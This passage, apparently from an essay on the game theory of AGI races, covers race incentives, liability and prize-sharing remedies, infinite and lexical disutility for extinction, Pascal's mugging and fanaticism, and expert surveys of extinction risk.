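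They also identify a critical market size, above which companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and each company loses 300 if doom occurs. If three companies race and the risk of doom is 20 percent, the expected value of reaching AGI first is 80 − 60 = 20. If more companies join and raise the risk to 30 percent, the expected value falls to 70 − 90 = −20. But each company still tries to win, because it can expect −90 if an equally dangerous rival gets there first.

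These numbers are only illustrative, but the reasoning matches Dziuda's explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. The same reasoning leads the two players in Tan's game into the suicide region, but in this example the number of companies helps determine whether they reach it.

The critical size also affects whether limits on computing power would help. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. But in a market with few companies, it can also reduce the risk of doom, because they have more to spend on safety, so restricting their resources could make AGI more dangerous. Above the critical size, the effect on risk reverses, and restricting resources could make AGI safer.

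UChicago Harris reports that a company could also make the race safer by convincingly committing to slower development, because its rivals should slow down too. But with Gan's baseline numbers, a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others' pace. If rivals do not respond enough, each company may prefer rules that bind all of them. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may therefore have selfish reasons to call for regulation.

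### Making the deployer pay

Tan compares the race with the decision of a social planner, an imaginary authority that maximises the two players' combined payoff. Both players suffer D if AGI goes wrong, so the planner counts a loss of 2D and deploys only when

V > (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

With the earlier values of I = 1 and π = 0.8, and with D = 100, the thresholds are:

| Decision-maker | Deploys once V exceeds |
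|---|---|
| A player who expects its rival to deploy immediately | 1.25 |
| A player who expects its rival never to deploy | 26.25 |
| Tan's planner | 51.25 |
| A planner who counts five times the two players' loss | 251.25 |

The last row is an addition to Tan's analysis. His planner ignores everyone outside the two competing countries. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population, so a planner who counted everyone equally would use a loss about five times as large.

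Tan proposes making the player who deploys unsafe AGI liable for an additional loss. Because its rival does not share this loss, it does not cancel when a player compares leading with following. A liability of 2D, or 200 in this example, would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 51.25, the planner's threshold. A liability of 20 would raise it only to 6.25.

After extinction, nobody would be left to collect or pay a penalty. Tan agrees that one triggered by extinction would be useless. He suggests that developers deposit the money beforehand with an independent custodian and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. They would lose the deposit even if the AGI turned out to be safe.

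A deposit solves the problem of collecting the money, but it doesn't match Tan's formula, which charges the developer only if its AGI is unsafe. If everyone dies, losing the deposit makes the developer no worse off. The deposit deters the developer because it might survive and win the prize but lose its money. When a penalty matters only in that case, a deposit of 50 raises the threshold by 50, to the planner's 51.25. The deposit is a quarter of the liability Tan calculates, but still almost as large as the prize at that threshold.

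Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that a player might willingly forfeit a smaller deposit for total dominance. No higher authority could easily force the United States or China to pay. If the certifier approved a dangerous system by mistake, the developer would forfeit nothing.

Tan also argues that a smaller liability, set with survivable disasters in mind, would help prevent extinction. He reasons that developers cannot tell in advance how bad a failure will be, and he expects the same misalignment to cause both kinds of disaster. His argument works if the same precautions prevent both. But a company could fix the faults that cause frequent, limited accidents and still neglect the rare faults that might kill everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes this pattern.

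Independent checks without a financial penalty might achieve less. In September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This voluntary agreement commits them to internal safety controls and outside auditors but sets no penalties or limit on speed. Gan estimates that if such audits led each lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4 percent.

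### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to raise S, the follower's share of the prize, which doesn't require anyone to pay after a catastrophe. The share that raises the players' threshold to the planner's is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With I = 1 and π = 0.8, the follower needs 40 percent of the prize if D is 10, 48.8 percent if D is 100, and 49.9 percent if D is 1,000. A worse catastrophe therefore requires a more equal split. Combining prize sharing with liability reduces how much of each is needed. If D is 100 and the follower gets a quarter of the prize, the necessary liability under Tan's formula falls from 200 to 97.5.

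Tan suggests that a windfall clause could share the prize in this way. But *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* proposes that companies promise part of any extremely large profits to good causes, not to their rivals. In Tan's model, if the leader gave 48.8 percent to causes that neither player valued, the threshold would rise only from 1.25 to about 2.4, and reaching 51.25 would require giving away almost 98 percent. Military dominance would be even harder to share than profits.

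In Gan's model, labs could remove the contest by sharing their research instead. If every lab immediately published its findings on AI capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's work would bring AGI closer for all of them. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Gan warns that real publication would fall short of this ideal, because labs could delay it or keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

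## What happens to the analysis if extinction is infinitely bad?

If extinction is an infinite loss, as Schell holds, no finite prize can make up for it. But this doesn't always stop a race. An infinite D makes small and large risks of extinction equally bad, and in some of the races described above it makes recklessness stable where a large finite D would have prevented it.

### The continuity axiom

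Modellers multiply payoffs by probabilities because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy a short list of axioms, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. One of these axioms is continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) uses a version in which, whenever an outcome B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

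Let A be safe victory, B a world without AGI, and C extinction. Continuity requires a probability of extinction at which gambling on AGI is as good as B. That probability is the acceptable risk, p* = V/(V + D), which lies strictly between 0 and 100 percent whenever V and D are positive and finite. If the disutility D is infinite, no such probability exists, because the gamble is better than B at zero risk, where victory is certain, and worse than B at any higher risk, where its expected payoff is minus infinity.

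Most people's behaviour conforms to the axiom even when one of the outcomes is death, though the axiom can sound callous in that case. Someone who would not agree to be killed for any sum of money will still take a small risk of a fatal crash by driving across town to save ten dollars.

Bartha shows that an infinite payoff also violates two less controversial axioms. One requires that a gamble improve when one of its outcomes improves and the probabilities stay the same. But if extinction has a payoff of minus infinity, a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction has the same expected payoff whether the other outcome is a trillion dollars or one dollar. The other axiom requires that a gamble improve when the better outcome becomes more likely, but a 1 percent risk of extinction and a 99 percent risk both have an expected payoff of minus infinity.

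### When every risk scores the same

This difficulty also arises in Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should bet on God's existence because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) replies that this conclusion does not follow even if all of Pascal's premises are true. A person could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright.

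If extinction is an infinite loss, a lab that compares expected payoffs can't distinguish a small risk of it from a large one. Suppose a lab can pause, which is safe, or launch an AGI with a 10 percent risk of extinction. If it tosses a coin to decide, the risk is 5 percent and the expected payoff is minus infinity. If it launches only when a one-in-ten-million lottery ticket wins, the risk is one in 100 million, and the expected payoff is still minus infinity. The lab therefore has no reason to prefer the lottery to an immediate launch.

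Hájek argues that whatever people do, there is some chance that they will end up wagering for God, so every act has infinite expected utility and practical reasoning becomes useless. Similarly, the background risk of extinction gives abstaining an expected utility of minus infinity too, so the infinite loss no longer counts against building.

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben treats extinction caused by AI as an infinite loss if it is plausible enough to take seriously. But he thinks it is also plausible that humanity will die out because it never built an AI that could have saved it. He argues that the two infinite losses "cancel each other out", so the finite benefits of AI favour building it.

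Leben's argument fails because a finite benefit added to minus infinity still gives minus infinity, so the benefits cannot make one option better than the other. If they could, the same reasoning would favour building AI even if building carried a 90 percent risk of extinction and abstaining carried 1 percent. Tan's cancellation effect also needs a finite D, because infinity minus infinity has no defined value.

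### The race with an infinite loss

None of the race models above was solved for an infinite loss, but the result can be worked out from their equations. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, there is no risk if both states pause, so each has a finite payoff. If one state races alone, the risk is 12.3 percent and its payoff is minus infinity, so neither state would break a mutual pause. But if both are racing, a state that stops only lowers the risk from 15 to 12.3 percent. Its payoff is still minus infinity, so it has no reason to stop, and mutual racing is also stable.

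In this model, when the loss was finite but more than 8.9 times the value of a safe win, mutual racing was unstable and the pause was the only stable outcome. Making the loss infinite makes mutual racing a possible outcome again.

An infinite loss also reverses the earlier result about trust. In the LessWrong game with a 15 percent probability of doom, if D is 5.7 million times V, a side should pause even if it sees only a one-in-a-million chance that its rival will pause. If D is infinite, it has a reason to pause only if it is certain that its rival will, because any chance that the rival will build gives both pausing and building an expected payoff of minus infinity.

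Game theorists often discard a choice that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Racing is such a choice here, because it is worse than pausing if the rival pauses and no better if the rival races. Discarding it would leave only the mutual pause. But racing is worse only if the rival is certain to pause, and real competitors are never that sure of each other.

In the Tullock contest, every unit of effort adds to the risk. When D is a million times V, two rivals choose so little effort that the probability of extinction is about one in two million. When D is infinite, zero effort by every rival is an equilibrium, but so is every combination in which at least two rivals make some effort. For example, if two rivals make so much effort that extinction is 99 percent likely, and one of them stopping would reduce the risk to 90 percent, that rival still has no reason to stop because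 its payoff would remain minus infinity. A rival can improve its payoff by stopping only if no one else is making any effort. The model therefore allows both a complete halt and almost certain extinction, and gives no basis for predicting which will occur.

### Ranking survival first

According to Hájek, the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties in Pascal's Wager by choosing the act with the best chance of the infinite reward. For extinction, this means choosing the act with the lowest risk. Lexical priority makes minimizing that risk the main rule and uses the prize only to break ties.

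If every competitor's effort adds to the risk of extinction, giving lexical priority to avoiding extinction makes zero effort the only equilibrium, because each competitor minimises the risk by making no effort, whatever its rivals do. No finite loss has this effect in the Tullock contest.

If a competitor's effort does not change the risk at all, the competitor chooses based on the prize alone. In the LessWrong game, a side that is certain its rival will build faces the same risk whether or not it builds, so it builds too. But if it sees any chance that the rival will pause, building adds to the expected risk, so it pauses.

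| Game | Very large finite D | Infinite disutility | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or pause, second racer adds risk | Both pause | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Race or pause, second racer adds no risk | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| Tullock contest | Very little effort | No effort, or any effort by two or more rivals | No effort |

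The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.

Lexical priority can also reduce risk more than a very large finite loss does. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when each team knew only its own capability, the risk stayed above 33 percent however large the finite loss D became. Under lexical priority, full precautions by both teams are an equilibrium. A weak team that cut its safety level slightly would have a small chance of winning and a much smaller chance of causing a disaster, but even that chance of disaster would be enough to rule out the cut.

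The rule is much less helpful when a competitor thinks its own AGI would be slightly safer than its rival's. Suppose the rival is certain to deploy an AGI with a 20 percent risk of extinction. Lexical priority requires a company to deploy first if it puts its own AGI's risk at 19.9999999 percent, even if this bankrupts it, and to hold back if it puts the risk at 20.0000001 percent, even if deploying would make it rich. With a finite loss, the saviour premium shrinks along with the difference in risk. At D = 100, a difference this small is worth one ten-millionth of a unit, which is trivial compared with Tan's deployment cost of 1.

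No company can estimate its risk to nine digits, so a decision that depends on the last digit is in effect determined by errors in the estimate. If each of two rivals concludes that its own system is very slightly safer, both will race no matter what else they must sacrifice, and neither will see any value in a compromise over the prize.

### When there is no best choice

Under lexical priority, a company sometimes has no best choice. Suppose a rival will launch an AGI with a 10 percent risk unless a more careful company launches first. The careful company's AGI also starts with a 10 percent risk, but each $1 billion it spends on precautions halves that risk. The risk never reaches zero, so spending more is always better. If the company has a fixed budget, its best choice is to spend everything. If it can always raise more money, it has no best choice, and the game has no equilibrium.

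A company with a finite loss would stop spending on precautions once another dollar reduced its expected loss by only a dollar. If extinction would cost it $80 quadrillion, the value of everyone alive at Jones's price per life, it would spend about $22 billion. If extinction were a thousand times worse, it would spend about $10 billion more.

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne writes that when an infinite set of options has no best member, we can be morally required only to "almost maximize" or do enough. To apply this, the company has to decide how much risk is close enough to zero. If it stops at one in a billion because more safety would cost too much, it is weighing survival against money, which lexical priority forbids.

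### Why ordinary numbers cannot represent the ranking

An ordinary utility scale cannot express lexical priority for avoiding extinction. If extinction is assigned any finite utility, some small risk of it remains acceptable. If it is assigned minus infinity, no risk is acceptable, but a 1 percent risk then counts as exactly as bad as a 99 percent risk, whereas lexical priority prefers the 1 percent risk.

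Giving up the expected-value formula would not help. Every option with a lower risk of extinction must score above every option with a higher one, so the modeller would need a separate stretch of the number line for each probability of extinction, within which to rank the possible prizes. These stretches cannot all fit on the line, because the probabilities between 0 and 1 form a larger infinity than any set of non-overlapping stretches.

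This matters for games because of a theorem by John Nash. He proved that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random. His proof requires payoffs to change smoothly as the players' probabilities change. A choice that stays best as rivals' behaviour approaches some strategy must also be among the best against that strategy.

Lexical priority breaks this link. In the LessWrong game, pausing is best if the rival has any chance of pausing, however small, and the best choice switches to building only when that chance is exactly zero. This game still has equilibria, but some other games with lexical priority do not.

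Game theorists had accepted an argument by the mathematician Robert Thrall that they could do without the continuity axiom. In the early 1970s, Fishburn's *On the Foundations of Game Theory* called this belief folklore and disproved it with zero-sum games in which each player has only two or three choices.

One of Fishburn's examples, which gives only numbers, can be illustrated with an inspector and a developer. The developer breaks safety rules at one of two sites, and the inspector can visit only one. The inspector's absolute priority is catching the developer at site A, where the work is more dangerous. Catching it at site B matters only as a tie-breaker. The developer's absolute priority is to avoid being caught at site A, and avoiding being caught at site B is only a tie-breaker.

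If there is any chance that the developer will use site A, the inspector always goes there. The developer then moves to site B. The inspector follows, which leaves site A unguarded, so the developer returns to A. This cycle never ends, and choosing at random does not help.

With finite stakes, the same game has an equilibrium. If a catch at A is worth 99 times as much as a catch at B, each player chooses A 1 percent of the time. The inspector rarely needs to visit A because even a small chance of being caught there deters the developer. As the stakes at A grow, the required frequency of visits falls towards zero. With absolute priority, the inspector would want to visit A with the smallest probability above zero, but no smallest positive probability exists.

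In another of Fishburn's examples, the first priority is a matching game. One player wants both to make the same choice and the other wants them to differ. Normally, each would choose at random with equal odds, which is stable because neither can do better by favouring one option. But Fishburn gives the first player a slight preference for one option as a second priority. That player then always picks it, the opponent takes advantage, and the equilibrium disappears. Equilibria in which players choose at random depend on exact ties between options, which a second priority breaks.

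Lexical priority gives a single clear prediction for contests in which every competitor's effort adds to the risk. Fishburn's conclusion that game theory without the continuity axiom is "rather barren" is therefore too harsh for these contests. Later theorists also found uses for preferences that violate continuity, such as defining stricter versions of Nash equilibrium (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel 1991). But Fishburn's examples show that a modeller who adopts lexical priority can no longer assume that a game has an equilibrium.

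### Two kinds of repair

*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes two standard ways to represent preferences that violate continuity. One replaces each utility with an ordered list of numbers, and the other uses a number system that contains infinite numbers.

The first method gives each option a pair of numbers, such as its probability of survival and its expected prize. The decision-maker compares the second numbers only if the first are equal. Hájek presents a version of Pascal's Wager with separate "heavenly" and "earthly" values. This method ranks a 1 percent risk above a 99 percent risk, and pausing above tossing a coin. But it is only lexical priority, the rule by which a dictionary orders words, in numerical form, so it doesn't solve Fishburn's problem.

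The second method uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number). Hájek prefers a similar system, the surreal numbers. In both systems, half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. If D is an infinite number ω, a 1 percent risk of extinction gives an expected loss of 0.01ω, much less than the 0.99ω from a 99 percent risk.

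The earlier formulas for a finite loss D then still work with the infinite loss ω in place of D. The acceptable risk p* becomes V/(V + ω), which is infinitesimal but not zero. In the Tullock contest, two rivals each make an infinitesimal effort, and the probability of extinction is about V/(2ω). Multiplying this by ω gives each rival an expected loss of about V/2, the same as when D is finite and very large. The inspector's game has an equilibrium again, in which each player chooses site A with probability 1/(1 + ω).

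These equilibria require a company to spend an infinitesimal sum or an inspector to roll a die with an infinitesimal chance of landing on A, and nobody can do either. If the rivals in the Tullock contest can spend only ordinary amounts, they spend nothing, as they would under lexical priority.

The two methods also differ on infinitesimal risks. Hájek points out that an infinitesimal probability can cancel an infinite payoff, since 1/ω times ω is 1. With hyperreal numbers, an infinitesimal risk of extinction could therefore be worth taking for an ordinary prize, whereas under lexical priority it would be unacceptable.

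Hájek's main objection to both repairs is that there is always something larger. If salvation is worth ω, then 2ω would be better, so salvation is no longer the best thing possible, which Pascal believed it was. This is less of a problem for extinction, since it need not be the worst imaginable outcome. A more practical problem arises if a government also considers permanent subjugation by a rival infinitely bad. Suppose it sets subjugation at −ω and extinction at −10ω. It would then accept almost a 10 percent risk of extinction to avoid certain subjugation, just as it would if the losses were 1 and 10. The government would not trade survival for money, but it could still race out of fear of defeat.

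### Measuring from the worst outcome

Bartha instead uses relative utilities, which compare two outcomes by their distance from a third, the base point, rather than giving each outcome a single absolute value. The base point must be at least as bad as both outcomes. A is infinitely better than B relative to the base point if the decision-maker would give up B for a gamble between A and the base point, however small the chance of A.

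Someone who considers extinction infinitely bad would accept no risk of it for any improvement in the world, so extinction becomes the base point for scoring outcomes. Extinction scores 0, while a world without AGI and a safe victory both score 1. An option's expected score is therefore its probability of survival. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing scores 0.85 and pausing scores 0.877 when the rival races, so pausing is better and the tie that made mutual racing stable disappears.

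Bartha illustrates the same point with an example in which a highwayman robs Alex. Alex rates being murdered at minus infinity, so fleeing and cooperating have equal expected utility if each carries some risk of murder. A violent robber will kill Alex if Alex cooperates, but Alex might escape by fleeing if the robber is unfit. Under relative utilities, fleeing correctly ranks higher.

When the scores tie, Bartha discards any option that another dominates, then measures the remaining options again from a less terrible base point. This works in his example because the remaining options can no longer lead to the worst outcome. But if a rival is certain to build an equally dangerous AGI, extinction, the worst outcome, remains possible whatever a competitor does, so the base point cannot move and the tie remains. The competitor would need another rule, such as comparing the options by the prize.

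In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy objects that relative utilities rule out infinitesimal probabilities by assumption. He argues that this is hard to justify if infinitesimal probabilities are no more suspect than infinite utilities. The objection matters less for AGI, since nobody has suggested that the risk of AGI causing extinction is infinitesimal.

### Priority as a form of precaution

Bartha and the philosopher C. Tyler DesRoches later applied lexical utilities to the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against severe harm even when the evidence is uncertain. They defend the approach partly because ranking the severe harm first can justify precautions even when nobody can estimate the probabilities and losses well enough for an ordinary calculation.

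Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, accepts that the lexical utility model has practical advantages and satisfies every axiom of expected utility except continuity. But he argues that any such model faces a trilemma, and two of the possible outcomes are choice cycles and paralysis. Paralysis is easy to imagine in the case of extinction, because almost any policy, from a new airport to a change in school funding, might slightly alter humanity's chance of survival. A government that gave survival absolute priority would have to decide each policy on that basis alone. If it ignored small differences in risk, it could instead fall into a choice cycle, accepting a series of small increases and then rejecting their total.

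A large finite disutility gives a modeller most of what lexical priority offers. Hájek suggests this approach for Pascal's Wager, where a finite reward is enough if it would persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God an ordinary positive probability. Suppose that every choice in a race either leaves the risk of extinction unchanged or changes it by at least one in a trillion, and that no competitor can gain more than V. If D is more than a trillion times V, competitors will make the same choices as under lexical priority. Continuity still holds, and so does Nash's theorem. In a Tullock contest, where effort can be arbitrarily small, two rivals would still make some effort, but the probability of extinction would be only about one in two trillion.

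## Do tiny probabilities end up deciding everything?

A finite extinction loss a trillion times as large as the prize avoids the formal problems of an infinite loss. But a competitor facing such a loss would give up the whole prize rather than raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a trillion. Many philosophers think something has gone wrong when probabilities this small settle a decision, and they usually illustrate the problem with a story about a mugger.

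### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. The number is too long to write out in digits, so Yudkowsky uses a notation in which even a much smaller number is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than 7 trillion levels high.

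Yudkowsky considered a common rule for assigning probabilities, under which a claim is less likely the longer its shortest full description is. The stranger's story needs a long description, so its probability is minute. But adding one symbol to the threat can multiply the number of victims beyond comprehension while barely lengthening the description, so the expected loss of life is still enormous. He worried that an AI that calculated this way would pay, and that tiny differences between tiny probabilities would control everything else it did. He himself would not pay, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

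In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turns the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The expected gain is 100 happy days against a loss of one, so Pascal, who maximises expected utility, hands over the wallet. Every amount in the story is finite, so the objections to infinite utilities don't apply.

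One reply is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance of returning ten times the wallet's value, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times its value. In *Counting on numbers*, Baumann (2009) notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If doubling the promise always at least halves Pascal's confidence in it, a larger promise never improves the deal.

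### A mugger who threatens extinction

That reply is less useful when the enormous number does not come from the mugger. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour takes it from research on the long-term future. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and a steady population of a billion over that time would mean about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives.

A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes the pub's beer is also developing the only vaccine, and the brewery will fail unless it sells one more pint. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at one in a billion, and the chance that the rest is true, if the plague is real, at one in a million. Buying the stranger a pint therefore has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion lives, or ten lives on average.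 Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out later anyway. That reduces the average to a tenth of a life, which is still well worth the price of a pint.

The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life, even without a mugger. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the other shop's bright orange packaging might one day push a politician into a rash decision, and he hopes that such stories cancel out. The stranger replies that a story on each side does not make the two probabilities equal, and that even the smallest difference would decide where Pascal must shop.

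Like Pascal, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post hopes that the tiny probabilities cancel out. Typing a random string of letters might somehow cause a vast number of deaths, but it might just as well prevent them. This is convincing for random typing, because nobody has any evidence either way. In an AGI race there is evidence on both sides, and there is no reason to expect it to balance exactly.

### Fanaticism in a race

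Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any sure gain or loss. Expected-value reasoning leads to it whenever payoffs have no upper limit, because a probability p of a payoff above g/p has a higher expected value than a sure gain of g, however small p is.

The race models can become fanatical because they compare G with Δp·D, and a large enough extinction loss D makes Δp·D exceed G for any positive Δp, however small. Suppose that a competitor counts everyone's lives, that safe AGI is worth 10¹⁰ lives, and that extinction loses 10¹⁶. Even if the competitor would win the whole prize by racing and get nothing otherwise, it should hold back if racing adds more than one in a million to the total risk. With Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ future lives, the limit falls to one in 10⁴⁸.

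Nobody can estimate such differences, or even tell whether they are positive or negative. A lab that races might provoke its rivals into cutting corners, or it might displace a more reckless developer. Suppose one adviser thinks racing would raise the total risk by one in 10,000, and another thinks it would lower the risk by the same amount. Racing would also raise the lab's expected prize by 0.25V.

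| Extinction loss D | First adviser: net value of racing | Second adviser: net value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 10V | 0.249V | 0.251V |
| A million times V | −99.75V | 100.25V |

The lab races whichever adviser is right if the loss is the smaller one. If it is the larger one, the prize hardly matters, and the lab's choice depends on a disagreement between the advisers that no experiment could settle.

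The equilibrium is just as fragile, since none of the competitors race if they all believe the first adviser, and all of them race if they believe the second. A modeller who can't tell which adviser is right can't predict what will happen, even though the model has a precise solution in both cases.

### Enormous values on both sides

The astronomical value of the future, so far treated only as a reason not to race, can also be a reason to build AGI. Humanity might need AGI to reach such a future, or might die of something else while it waits. Suppose F, the value of a long and flourishing future, dwarfs everything else. Then building AGI is better than never building it whenever it gives humanity a better chance of reaching that future.

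If AGI carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and a surviving humanity has an even chance of reaching F, the chance of reaching F with AGI is 40 percent. Building AGI is better if the chance without it is 30 percent, and abstaining is better if that chance is 50 percent. The answer is the same whether F is 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵⁸, because F multiplies both chances. A decision-maker now has to compare two large probabilities instead of consulting tiny ones, with very little evidence about either.

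Delay is easier to justify than permanent abstention. A commenter on *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Bostrom's argument that how good a mature civilisation eventually becomes matters more than when it arrives. If humanity has a billion years left, a century's delay uses up about one ten-millionth of that time. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the total risk of extinction, including the risk from other dangers in the meantime, by more than one in ten million. That threshold is again very small, and someone would still have to show that delay lowers the risk at all.

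Even the sign of D is uncertain for anyone who adds up all future happiness and suffering. Wilkinson (2026) points out in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that if far-future lives were more likely to be miserable than happy, such a person would have to consider a higher chance of survival worse. This problem doesn't arise for a competitor who simply doesn't want everyone to die.

### Threatening a little extra risk

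A competitor with an enormous D is also easy to extort. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the nuclear version of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because the country making it would suffer too. A threat to slightly raise the chance of war is easier to believe, and Schelling described brinkmanship as a contest in taking such risks. He compared it to two climbers roped together near a cliff, where one can frighten the other by moving towards the edge.

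Suppose a rival threatens to add ε to the total risk of extinction unless a competitor makes a concession worth K. If the competitor believes the threat, giving in is better when

εD > K

If D is 10V, the rival must threaten an extra risk of more than 10 percent to obtain the whole prize. If D is a million times V, an extra risk of just over one in a million is enough. If the competitor gives survival lexical priority, any credible increase in risk is enough, and the rival can ask for anything that does not itself endanger humanity.

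A company could carry out such a threat simply by skipping a safety test. If it would lose only a third of V in a catastrophe, adding a one-in-a-million risk of one gives it an expected loss of about three ten-millionths of V, so it has little reason to back down. The threat is less believable between two competitors who fear extinction equally, because carrying it out would harm both of them to the same degree.

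Giving in also invites further demands. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post warns that anyone who takes extremely unlikely threats seriously can be manipulated by anyone willing to name a big enough number, and that others will find out. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post, suggests committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. It notes that this defeats Yudkowsky's mugger but not Bostrom's, who offers a trade. In a race, the commitment works only if rivals know about it and believe it. A competitor that puts survival above everything would want to break it as soon as a threat looked real.

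The demand can give such a competitor a reason to refuse. If a reckless rival demands that a careful lab hand over its lead, giving in might add more risk than the threat would.

### When the expected loss has no finite value

Expected losses can be infinite or undefined even if every possible outcome is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman derived such a result for climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem. People have limited data on how extreme the climate could become, so they cannot rule out very large falls in consumption. If the probability of larger falls shrinks more slowly than the harm from them grows, the expected harm is infinite.

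The welfare formula −1/c, which can make extinction infinitely bad by accident, shows how this happens. Under it, the harm roughly doubles each time consumption halves. If each further halving is three-quarters as likely as the one before, each step adds about one and a half times as much expected harm as the previous step, and the total grows without limit.

A modeller can stop the growth by setting a minimum level of consumption, but that minimum then largely determines the answer. If consumption can halve at most ten times, to about a thousandth of today's level, the expected harm is about 85 times the welfare gain from infinite wealth. If it can halve up to twenty times, to about a millionth, the harm is about 5,000 times that gain. Weitzman also put a limit on the loss, based on the value of human survival, and his theorem describes what happens as that limit grows.

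William Nordhaus, another economist, objected that the theorem depends on special assumptions, including that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society would have to spend almost everything it has to remove a negligible chance of ruin. Robert Pindyck showed that if marginal utility has an upper limit, willingness to pay to avoid a catastrophe stays finite even when extreme outcomes are fairly likely. Both objections also apply to extinction, but they don't refute Weitzman's broader point that when the worst outcomes dominate a calculation, the assumptions about those outcomes matter more than any data about ordinary ones.

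Wilkinson finds a similar problem that does not depend on how people value consumption. It appears in the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004. A player tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, as a gain when n is odd and a loss when n is even. The probability of this payoff is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

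In this order, the sum approaches 0.69. If we take two losses after each gain, the sum of the same terms approaches 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. The game therefore has no expected value, although every payoff is finite.

The future of humanity might be a gamble of this kind. If civilisation spreads to other galaxies, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry its settlements so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. If each settlement is also at least as likely to found a new one as to die out, extremely large amounts of future life are improbable, but not improbable enough to keep the expected amount finite. In Wilkinson's simplified version, making a given total 100 times larger reduces the chance of exceeding it only to about a tenth of what it was. The future could also be either good or miserable, so its expected value combines an infinite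 gain with an infinite loss and is undefined.

Even if a decision-maker doesn't believe this model, giving it any positive probability leaves every option without an expected value. They then cannot use ordinary expected value theory to determine whether racing is better than pausing, or even whether saving a child's life is better than doing nothing.

Wilkinson's solution is to cut equal slices of probability off the best and worst ends of the distribution, calculate the expected value of what remains, and let the slices shrink towards zero. To compare two options, he does the same with the differences between their outcomes, matched from worst to best. On this method, saving the child is better, as it should be. But if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of survival is also better than any finite sure gain. A competitor who reasons this way would rank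 survival ahead of any finite prize, even though the model gives extinction no infinite payoff.

An earlier draft of *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) presented this as support for an even stronger form of longtermism, the view that the best choices are often those that most improve the far future. The 2026 version calls the result "perhaps surprising and counterintuitive" and allows that the method might fail on more complicated models. It also discusses theories that would avoid the problem by giving extreme outcomes less weight.

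All this applies to a decision-maker who counts every future life equally, but a company that considers only its own stake has an ordinary expected payoff.

### How likely do experts think extinction is?

Pascal's mugging relies on probabilities such as one in a quadrillion. Many AI researchers put the danger from AI at several percent or more, although the questions they answer usually include outcomes other than extinction.

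The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports the results of its 2023 survey. For one question, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

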